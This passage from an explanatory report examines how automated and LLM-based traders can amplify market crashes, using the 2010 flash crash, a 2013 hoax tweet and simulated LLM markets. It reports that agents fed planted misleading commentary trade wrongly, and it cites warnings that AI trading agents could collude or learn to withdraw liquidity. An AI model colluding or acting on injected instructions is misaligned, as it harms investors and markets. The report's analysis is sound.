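Crypto exchanges run the same loop with fewer pauses. A trader with $1,000 can often hold $10,000 or more of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software automatically sells the position before then, say after a 9% fall. The trader usually isn't called first or given a day to find more cash. Trading also continues at night and at weekends, when there are fewer buyers.

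On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened large new tariffs on Chinese goods and crypto prices dropped. The drop triggered automatic sales, which lowered prices further and triggered more sales. Market data firms estimated that exchanges forcibly closed roughly $19 billion of positions over about a day. Deciding to close each position required only a formula that compared the trader's remaining stake with a minimum, and no AI.

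The $19 billion measures the size of the positions, including the borrowed part, so the trader in the example would add about $10,000 to the total after losing $1,000. It also includes positions held by some traders who had bet on a fall, whose forced purchases would have pushed prices up. The total isn't enough to calculate k, which requires knowing how far prices would have fallen on the tariff news alone.

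### Japanese shares, 5 August 2024

The cause of another sudden fall is more open to dispute. On Monday 5 August 2024 the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, fell by 12.4%, then regained much of the loss the next day. Meng and Chen cite this fall, along with Lyft's jump, as a case of algorithms responding in the same way, this time to a modest change in interest rates. But they mention it only in passing and present no trading records from that day.

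The usual alternative explanation is the unwinding of the yen carry trade, in which investors borrow yen at low interest rates and buy assets elsewhere that pay more. Suppose a fund with $2 million of its own borrows 1.5 billion yen when a dollar buys 150 yen, which gives it another $10 million to invest. If the yen then rises to 140 per dollar, repaying the loan costs $10.7 million, and the fund has lost more than a third of its own money. To cut its debt, it sells assets and buys yen, which raises the yen further and hurts every other fund with the same trade. The Bank of Japan had raised its interest rate a few days before the fall, and the yen was climbing quickly.

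Danielsson and Shin describe a clear precedent from October 1998, long before LLM agents, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Over that week it lost about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark, as one would expect if investors were rushing to repay yen loans in particular.

The carry trade is the better-supported explanation for the forced selling in August 2024, but it may not explain the whole fall in share prices. A stronger yen reduces the value of Japanese exporters' foreign earnings, and weak American employment figures had just given investors another reason to worry. The carry trade and automated selling also overlap as explanations, since a fund that must repay a yen loan may well use a program to sell. To separate them, researchers would need records of who sold and why, like those the task force collected in 1987.

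### Simulated markets of LLM traders

None of these cases involved LLM agents as the main traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested whether such agents would create feedback of their own, using simulated markets in which every trader was a language model. It adapted a 1980s experiment in which human traders regularly produced bubbles (prices well above an asset's true value) followed by crashes.

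Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. The true value of a share was 14, because 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 a round. The experimenters gave the agents this value in their instructions and bought back every share at that price after the 20 rounds. Each round, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast prices and placed orders, and software set the price at which the most shares would change hands. Agents could not borrow and so could not face margin calls, which meant that any feedback had to come from what they expected prices to do.

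Bubbles did appear, with the average price across all the markets rising above 14 in the early rounds and later coming back down. The agents followed trends. For each extra 1% the price had just risen, they raised their forecasts for ten rounds ahead by about 0.4–0.6%. When they offered to buy more shares than others offered to sell, the price tended to rise in the next round, which encouraged them to forecast further rises. In their written plans, agents in bubbles were more likely to acknowledge that the share was overpriced and say they would sell it to someone else later.

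But results varied greatly between models. In markets of 20 copies of Llama 3.1 70B, prices were typically about 11 away from the true value of 14, compared with about 0.2 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. In mixed markets, with 12 agents from each of two models, the steadier model sometimes stabilised the other's trading but sometimes followed it into a bubble.

An earlier study with nearly the same design had much more reassuring results. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that most of their six models kept prices fairly close to 14, and far closer than human traders did, although two produced marked bubbles. Results differed between the two studies even for the same model. In markets of GPT-4o agents, prices were typically about 0.9 from the true value in Henning and colleagues' experiment and 5.3 in Ouyang and Sui's. The difference may be due to the instructions,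 the number of rounds, or chance, since Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. Whatever the reason, a model's behaviour in one simulated market is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Ouyang and Sui also changed the agents' prompts to encourage or discourage 20 habits that economists associate with bubbles. The results appear to be average prices, though they don't label the units clearly. The figure was 17.0 with the ordinary prompt.

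| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it later | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Copying other traders | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Fear of losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

The top three rows are not very surprising, since agents told to chase rising prices can be expected to do so. The more useful finding is that a prompt could also calm the market. Discouraging belief in a new era removed about two thirds of the overpricing, and eight of the 20 discouraging prompts lowered prices by a statistically significant amount. Prompts about copying others had little effect, perhaps because agents saw only prices and trading volumes, not other traders' individual actions. In these tests, every agent in a market received the same change of prompt, whereas Robinhood's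 customers write their own instructions. Some will ask for the trend-following that made these bubbles larger.

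## When automated traders stop quoting prices

Forced selling does more damage when fewer traders are offering to buy. In the example of the leveraged funds, k rose from 0.6 to 0.9 because market makers quoted smaller quantities, even though the funds had not borrowed more. Market makers tend to do this when others urgently need to sell, and each usually has a good reason.

### How a market-making program sets its quotes

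A market-making program quotes prices on either side of its estimate of what a share is worth, say £10. The gap has to cover its losses to sellers who know bad news that hasn't reached the price yet. Suppose a fraction m of sellers have such news, and the price falls by J after they sell. If the program buys at h below its estimate, it gains h from each ordinary seller and loses J − h to each informed one. It breaks even when:

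(1 − m)h = m(J − h), which gives h = mJ

If 2% of sellers are informed and their news is worth 50p, the program breaks even by quoting 1p either side of £10, at £9.99 and £10.01. On a day of alarming headlines, perhaps 10% of sellers are informed and their news is worth £1, so the program has to quote £9.90 and £10.10 to break even.

It also has to worry about the shares it already holds. In a standard formula from Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov's 2008 paper *High-frequency Trading in a Limit Order Book*, the program moves the midpoint of its quotes away from its estimate of the share's value:

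midpoint = estimated value − q × c × σ² × τ

A program that has bought a lot of shares lowers both its buying and selling quotes by qcσ²τ, where q is the number of shares it holds, c is how much the firm dislikes risk, σ is how much the price swings and τ is the time left in the trading period. The lower quotes put off sellers and attract buyers. Because σ is squared, a holding that lowers the quotes by 1p on a calm morning lowers them by 9p if price swings triple.

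The firm also sets a loss limit, which works like a bank's value-at-risk limit. If the limit is £1,000 in a bad minute, the program can hold 20,000 shares when a bad minute means a 5p fall in the share price, but only 2,000 when it means a 50p fall. A program that already holds 5,000 must then stop buying from people in a hurry to sell, which is how it normally makes money, and quickly sell 3,000 shares itself.

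Many programs also stop trading altogether if the price moves too far or the data look wrong. A 20% fall in a few seconds might be a crash or a faulty data feed, and the firm can't tell which straight away. Even buying at a very low price can be risky, because exchanges sometimes cancel trades at absurd prices. If a market maker buys shares at £3 and resells them at £8, the exchange might cancel the purchase but not the sale, leaving the market maker owing shares it doesn't have.

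### The liquidity that other programs count on

Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 2,000 shares at close to the current price. A fund's execution program has 5,000 shares to sell and calculates that this will hardly move the price, since the market makers are offering to buy 20,000 in total. If one market maker leaves, the others are still offering to buy 18,000 and the calculation holds. If all ten cut their offers to 200 shares, they will buy only 2,000 in total, and the program has to sell the other 3,000 to buyers bidding much lower.

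Price quoting is a complementary process, meaning an activity that an automated decision relies on. The fund's program sets how fast to sell using data from days when market makers kept quoting prices. A lender's margin rule also relies on market makers, because the lender must be able to sell a borrower's shares quickly if the borrower doesn't pay. Each market maker's own loss limit relies on somebody else buying the shares that the market maker needs to sell.

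Heavy selling can itself lead market makers to quote less or withdraw, because it makes prices swing more and leaves them holding more shares. The fund's estimate of its price impact may therefore become too low once it starts selling.

### The flash crash in the futures market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% as investors worried about Greek government debt. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, wrote with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and completed that September.

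The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Outstanding offers to buy them had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. Mother Jones' *what caused flash crash* (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have sold the contracts as a block, given the order to a broker or managed the sale itself. Instead it used an execution program set to sell at 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the firm carried out partly by hand and partly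 with programs that also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. By 2:41 they together held about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum, so they began to sell. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, and the price fell 3%. Index arbitrage then spread the selling to the stock market, as it had in 1987.

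The high-frequency traders were soon trading mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. By then, offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

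At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds because further sales threatened to set off a cascade of price falls. When trading restarted, there were more buyers and fewer sellers, and prices soon began to rise. Some buyers might have arrived then anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove the pause ended the crash.

### How volume sped up the selling

The execution program sold faster as trading volume rose. This is usually sensible, because a busy market can absorb a bigger order. But when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though no one wants to hold more of them.

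Suppose fast traders resell each contract n times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Each contract that the program sells then adds 1 + n to the volume, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that. One sale therefore leads to another 0.09 × (1 + n) sales. If all other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, the program's selling settles at these rates:

| Times fast traders resell each contract | Further sales caused by each sale | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
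|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

If fast traders resold each contract more than about ten times, the program would keep selling faster until it had nothing left. The arithmetic is the same as for the forced-sales multiplier, except that the program reacts to volume instead of price. A limit on price or time would have stopped this feedback.

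The real program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, or 6,700 a minute. Yet prices rose during those six minutes because buyers willing to hold the contracts had returned, so the program did far less harm while selling more than twice as fast.

### Shares for a penny

Many individual shares were hit hardest after the E-mini had begun to recover. The sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in many market makers' systems so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms came back with wider quotes or smaller quantities, and a significant number stayed out of the market. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their shares. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, where few buyers remained.

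Market makers had a duty to keep quoting prices. Some met it with "stub quotes", which were so far from the market price that nobody was expected to accept them, such as offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. Once the realistic offers to buy had gone, orders to sell at any price were matched with the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for one cent.

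More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. still sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds, were at least 60% above or below that price. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. An investor who had sold $40 shares for $10 therefore got them back, while one who had sold them for $20 did not. The main indices ended the day about 3% down.

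### Whether high-frequency traders caused it

The most detailed study of the E-mini traders is *The Flash Crash*, which Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues published in 2017. They used records that identified the account behind each trade, and compared 6 May with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash. As prices fell, these traders kept trading as they had on the previous days, in huge volumes but without holding more than a few thousand contracts.

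This was harmless on an ordinary day, when somebody else soon wanted the contracts. On 6 May it meant some of the market's busiest traders could absorb only a small fraction of a 75,000-contract sale. An earlier version of the study concluded that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile. The two findings are compatible, because a trader can make a crash worse by following its usual rules.

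"Withdrawal" covers two different things. Market makers stopped quoting prices in many individual shares, whereas high-frequency traders in E-mini futures kept trading, but that market ran out of buyers willing to hold their contracts.

### The exchange's objection

CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the importance of the 75,000-contract sale. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the order made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million E-mini contracts and less than 9% of trading while it was being carried out. CME also called the order a legitimate hedge and said the market's pessimism was clear well before it.

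Percentages of trading volume understate how much the program mattered. If traders pass one contract around ten times, volume rises by ten, but somebody has to keep only one contract. A better comparison is with all investors who sold without quickly buying back. Between 2:32 and 2:45 these investors, including the fund manager, sold just over 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers took about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were therefore more than 40% of this selling, and more than the gap of roughly 30,000 between the two groups.

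CME was right that the order alone does not explain the crash, and Kyle and Obizhaeva's model of price impact supports this. Investors had sold as many contracts before without a crash. The sale on 6 May was unusual because it happened so quickly in a market that had already lost more than half of its offers to buy.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He used a program that placed large offers to sell a little above the market price, moved them as the price moved and cancelled them before anyone could buy. This is spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

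The offers could lower the price without any sales, because other programs read the order book and treat many sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall. The authorities said that on 6 May Sarao's program had kept nearly $200 million of such offers in the book for about two hours before the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

The guilty plea shows that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. His false offers were worth about a twentieth of the fund manager's real sale, and he switched off the program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the complete order book and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the official explanation of a large, badly executed sale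 in a nervous market.

Sarao may still have weakened the market slightly by frightening off some buyers before 2:40. Nobody can test how much difference this made. But he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, so the state of the market must have mattered at least as much as his orders.

### Cheaper trading on most days

The case for automated market making is strong in normal times. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began phasing in software that automatically updated its displayed quotes, starting with some shares before others. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered start to separate the effect of automation from other changes. Automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Quotes also adjusted to news faster, so market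 makers lost less to informed traders and could charge everyone less.

Evidence from stressed markets is more mixed. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied the most extreme ten-second price moves on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. When one share moved on its own, high-frequency traders on average bought while others rushed to sell and sold while others rushed to buy. When several shares had extreme moves at once, they on balance added to the pressure. A firm can absorb a shock to one share with money it makes on hundreds of others, but a shock to all of them uses up its risk limits on every share.

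Human dealers do not always keep quoting prices either. In October 1987, many dealers in smaller American shares stopped answering their telephones. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded within 12 minutes, without any obvious news. According to a joint report by five US agencies, fast trading firms continued to quote prices, though for smaller quantities, while bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and at times stopped quoting.

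When new American tariffs caused sharp falls in share prices in April 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* for that month described a drop in liquidity in shares and government bonds, but broadly orderly trading. Markets withstood a serious shock, which is encouraging, but this is limited evidence of how they would handle a faster one. Prices had days to adjust in 2025, whereas the worst of the 2010 fall took less than five minutes.

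Markets also now depend more on these firms. In *Frenemies at the gates*, a Bank of England speech from early 2026, Jackson said that the largest principal trading firms, which trade with their owners' money, now earn as much from trading as the major global investment banks. Such firms may have more money to absorb a bad day's losses than their predecessors had in 2010, but the loss of even one would leave a larger gap in the market.

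The benefits and costs also fall on different investors. Suppose automated market making saves 0.2% on every trade, but on one day in a thousand it costs sellers 5%. An investor who sells on random days loses an average of 0.005% per sale because of the bad days, far less than the saving. A leveraged fund that must sell when prices fall might make one sale in ten on a bad day. It would lose an average of 0.5% per sale, more than it saves. So automated market making can benefit most investors and still make forced selling more dangerous.

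### AI agents as market makers

Officials have begun to ask whether AI agents would make such withdrawals more likely. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed this in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could threaten liquidity provision, make markets more volatile and collude.

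Hall had raised this concern earlier, in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), which considered trading programs built on neural networks. Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* summarises his two main fears as markets that become brittle and highly correlated, and programs whose incentives no longer match the public good. Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that he told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. His later warning doesn't contradict this, because it concerns what AI agents could do and doesn't claim that they have already drained a market of liquidity.

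It is reasonable to fear that automated traders will stop quoting prices, because a program trained only to make profits could easily learn to do so. Suppose that in a falling market, continuing to quote earns £100 four times out of five and loses £1,000 the fifth time. Quoting then loses £120 on average, while withdrawing neither earns nor loses money. A Q-learning program that tried both often enough would learn to withdraw. Its quotes might have saved other investors £5,000, but its reward doesn't include that benefit.

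Fixed rules can cause the same withdrawal as learned policies, and did in 2010. But a firm can look up the price at which a fixed rule stops trading, and a supervisor could collect these prices from every market maker. A learned policy may have no single written stopping point, so the firm may have to test it to find out when it stops trading. Its training may also have included so few crashes that the firm can largely only guess how it will behave in the next one.

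AI could also help. A more capable agent might recognise that a share was falling because of a clumsy order, not bad news, and buy while simpler programs were pausing. Anyone who bought Accenture for a few dollars in 2010 and held on would have made a large profit if the exchanges had let the trade stand. But the agent would need enough money to keep buying, and its firm would have to let it hold the shares while the price was still falling.

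## Many models making the same mistake

An agent that buys during a crash can steady the market only if it values the share differently from the agents that are selling. Traders usually disagree about what a company is worth, so when one fund overestimates its value and another underestimates it, their orders partly cancel out. A correlated error is a mistake that many decision-makers make at once, so it does not average out.

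Correlated errors can look like herding from outside, but they can occur even when firms don't watch each other. Herding means following what others do instead of one's own information, as when a fund buys a share it thinks is overpriced because others are buying it. Two banks that use the same faulty credit model, by contrast, will reject the same good borrower even if neither knows what the other decided. Hiding traders' orders from one another would therefore reduce herding but do nothing about correlated errors.

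### Why errors stop cancelling out

Suppose N funds each estimate the value of a share. Let σ be the typical size of one fund's error (its standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two funds' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average error, which is the square of its typical size, is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

When ρ isn't negative, each fund's error can be split into a part that all the funds share and a part of its own. The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N comes from the funds' own parts, which cancel out more completely as the number of funds grows. The shared part produces the term ρσ², which doesn't contain N, so adding more funds doesn't reduce it.

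With 100 funds and a σ of £10, unrelated errors give a variance of 100/100 = 1, so the average estimate is typically wrong by £1. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 0.7 + 30 = 30.7, and the average is typically wrong by about £5.50.

| Number of funds | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| 10 | £3.20 | £4.40 | £6.10 | £8.50 |
| 100 | £1.00 | £3.30 | £5.50 | £8.40 |
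| 10,000 | £0.10 | £3.20 | £5.50 | £8.40 |

At a ρ of 0.3, even a million funds are only about as accurate on average as three independent ones.

These errors reach the market as orders. If each fund buys 1,000 extra shares for every £1 by which it overestimates the value, and sells 1,000 for every £1 by which it underestimates it, the errors of 100 independent funds typically produce a net order to buy or sell 100,000 shares. If the errors are correlated with ρ at 0.3, the net order is typically about 554,000 shares.

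The market's overall estimate can get worse even when every fund's estimates improve. Suppose all 100 funds replace their analysts, whose errors were unrelated, with similar AI models that are twice as accurate. That halves σ to £5, but if it also raises ρ from 0 to 0.3, the typical error of the funds' average estimate rises from £1 to about £2.80.

### August 2007: similar portfolios

Many computer-driven hedge funds are market-neutral, meaning they buy shares their models rate as cheap and sell short an equal value of shares they rate as expensive. If the whole market falls, they lose on the shares they own and gain on the ones they shorted. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suddenly lost a great deal of money. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%.

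*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund with this kind of portfolio had to close it quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on investments linked to American mortgages. This meant selling the cheap shares and buying back the expensive ones. Suppose another fund with £100 million of its own money has the same positions, with £400 million on each side. If the first fund's trades push the cheap shares down by 2% and the expensive ones up by 2%, the second fund loses £8 million on each side, a total of 16% of its own money, even if the market as a whole hasn't moved.

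The pattern of losses fits this explanation. The funds were hit hard on Tuesday and Wednesday, when share and bond markets moved relatively little. Many cut their positions to limit the damage, which caused further losses for the others. The price moves largely reversed on Friday, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the main sale to Monday, between the market's opening and about 1 p.m. They also inferred that market makers put less money at risk from Wednesday onwards, leaving the funds with fewer buyers.

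The funds shared an error about risk, though Friday's recovery suggests that their models had not been badly wrong about which shares were cheap. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the risk models had been right, a move that large would practically never have happened even once. The risk models relied on past prices, and Khandani and Lo think few people realised how many funds had since built similar portfolios by similar methods.

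This account is plausible but not proven. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated simple strategies of the same type. They describe their conclusions as tentative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had seen the whole picture.

### April 2013: a shared false report

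Funds with different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the Dow index fell by 143 points, or 1%, within about two minutes. The agency quickly denied the report, and the index had recovered ten minutes after the tweet. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* puts the temporary loss in the value of the S&P 500's companies at $136.5 billion. In 2016, American prosecutors charged members of a Syrian hacking group over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three Syrians charged by U.S. in string of cyber attacks*.

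It is unclear whether people or programs sold first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that high-frequency traders first reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond to new data within milliseconds, so he thought people had sold first and programs had then followed the falling price. Dawn quoted others who thought the programs had reacted to the words themselves, since professional investors would have looked for a second source before selling. In Hunsader's account, people made the shared error and programs amplified it, while in the other account the programs made it themselves. Trading firms keep their programs secret, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

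*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how recent language models would respond to the same tweet. Three models were given a holding of 300 shares, recent prices and the text of the tweet, with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of its decisions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96%. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always kept the shares, usually because the report was unconfirmed.

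With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers called the tweet a hoax or mentioned the 2013 hack. It had apparently recognised a famous incident from its training data, which would not help it detect a new hoax.

Wang and Saxena then put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market about as liquid as the market for a thinly traded share. With 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, the tweet caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in every run. The agents held only 90,000 shares in total, whereas a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes in the same market lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more because each sold its whole holding at once and all acted within about four minutes. With Luna agents, the tweet had no effect. Every agent in each market used the same model, so the results show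 the most extreme case.

### When a better shared model makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without unusual events such as hoaxes and forced sales, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each choose one candidate from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluation or a shared algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

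Take two banks that each have room for one large loan. Only one of the many applicants would be profitable. Each bank's own analyst puts her first 50% of the time, and the two analysts' mistakes are unrelated. The shared model puts her first 70% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that any analyst or model that doesn't put her first ranks her too low to be chosen at all. A bank's chance of lending to her is then:

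| | Rival uses its analyst | Rival uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses its own analyst | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Bank uses the shared model | 52.5% | 35% |

Each bank does better with the shared model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 35% chance of lending to the profitable applicant. If both had kept their analysts, each would have had a 37.5% chance. The applicant's chance of getting a loan is 70% with the shared model and 75% with the analysts. If the shared model misses her, both banks turn her down, whereas a second analyst, judging independently, might notice her when the first does not.

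Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this trap can exist however good the firms' own evaluations are, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm before it was less accurate. Even then, the trap exists only for some levels of accuracy, which in the example means that the shared model finds the applicant between 67% and 75% of the time. Below 67%, a bank whose rival used the model would do better to keep its analyst, and above 75%, both banks and the applicant would be better off with the model.

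The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves other models of monoculture for later work. Models of this kind leave out prices, however. When many traders make the same mistake, they move the price on which others act, which doesn't happen when two banks overlook the same good borrower.

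### Whether better models agree more

The effect of better AI on the whole market depends on whether σ falls by enough to make up for any rise in ρ. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the correlation ρ directly. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the size of price swings and analysts' views. They asked each model about each scenario five times and averaged its answers.

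All sensible traders should buy when a share is priced below its value, so agreement between models about that is no cause for concern. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, removed that part of its behaviour, and compared the rest for each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether general ability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on users' preferences (p ≤ 0.001 for each). Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. In a very large group of these models, the variance of the average would still be about 0.010, roughly half the 0.021 for a single model, so ρ in the formula is about 0.5.

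The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect all six. What remained after removing the response to the price gap was not necessarily a mistake either. If the analysts' comments contained useful information, capable models would be right to respond to them in the same way.

However, a much larger study of ordinary test questions supports the main finding. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared up to 349 models in pairs. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Likely reasons include training on much of the same text and later training towards answers that people prefer, but neither study establishes the cause.

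### Accurate and misleading information in a simulated market

Similar behaviour can be useful if it is right. Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language model agents that saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, and the others bought and sold at random. All the agents in a given market ran on the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

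The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When agents did all the trading, the average gap between the two was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

The result reversed when the agents read misleading commentary. In every round, each agent received eight comments, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When the true value was 120, the comments made the asset look worth less than 100, so agents sold when they should have bought. When only agents traded, their mistakes all pushed the price in the same direction, so the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders, whose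 orders mostly cancel out.

Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the eight comments were replaced with eight vague, mixed ones, all three models traded in the right direction every time, so the errors came from what the comments said, not just from how many there were.

This was a harsh test. The comments all agreed, they gave the agents an instruction as well as false information, and nobody corrected them for 100 rounds. The Associated Press, by contrast, corrected the false tweet within minutes. The simulation also had no informed investors who could ignore the commentary and profit by betting against the agents. In a real market, a share trading 25% below its value would probably attract such investors.

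The simulation was also small and simple, with only one asset. Ross and colleagues ran each version just five times with accurate information and three times with commentary. The market maker always quoted prices with the same 0.5% gap, and orders always moved the price in proportion to their size. A market maker that withdrew under pressure, or funds that had borrowed to invest, could have made the results worse. The experiment shows that a shared false belief can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but the figure of five to seven times is not a forecast for any real market.

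### Agents that ignore the crowd

A Federal Reserve study seems to suggest the opposite. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats a 2009 experiment on herding whose original traders were 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader privately sees either a white signal, which suggests the asset is worth 100, or a blue one, which suggests 0. The signal is right 70% of the time. The traders act one after another, and everyone can see the earlier trades.

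Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with agents based on four language models. They ran one version in which the price adjusted fully to each trade and another in which it adjusted slowly, so that copying earlier traders could be profitable.

| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal, price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |
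| Traded the same way whatever the signal, price adjusts fully | 19% | 9% |
| Traded the same way whatever the signal, price adjusts slowly | 12% | 0% |

In the few cases where agents ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee therefore suggest that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles that grow because people copy each other.

The agents' written reasoning shows why they didn't herd. In nearly two thirds of decisions, they valued the asset using their own signal alone, at 70 for white and 30 for blue, and ignored what the earlier trades might reveal. In one example from Hansen and Lee's November 2025 slides, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing. The price was about 62, and the agent reasoned that it should sell on a blue signal because the asset would then be worth only 30. Given the earlier trades, the expected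 value was 83 even with a blue signal, so the agent should have bought.

The agents' independence was therefore partly a mistake, and it lowered their earnings. When Hansen and Lee told agents when copying would be profitable, average earnings in the slow-price version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, and the agents followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. A trading firm that wants profits has good reason to give such instructions, so agents used commercially may be less reluctant to herd.

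### How both findings can hold

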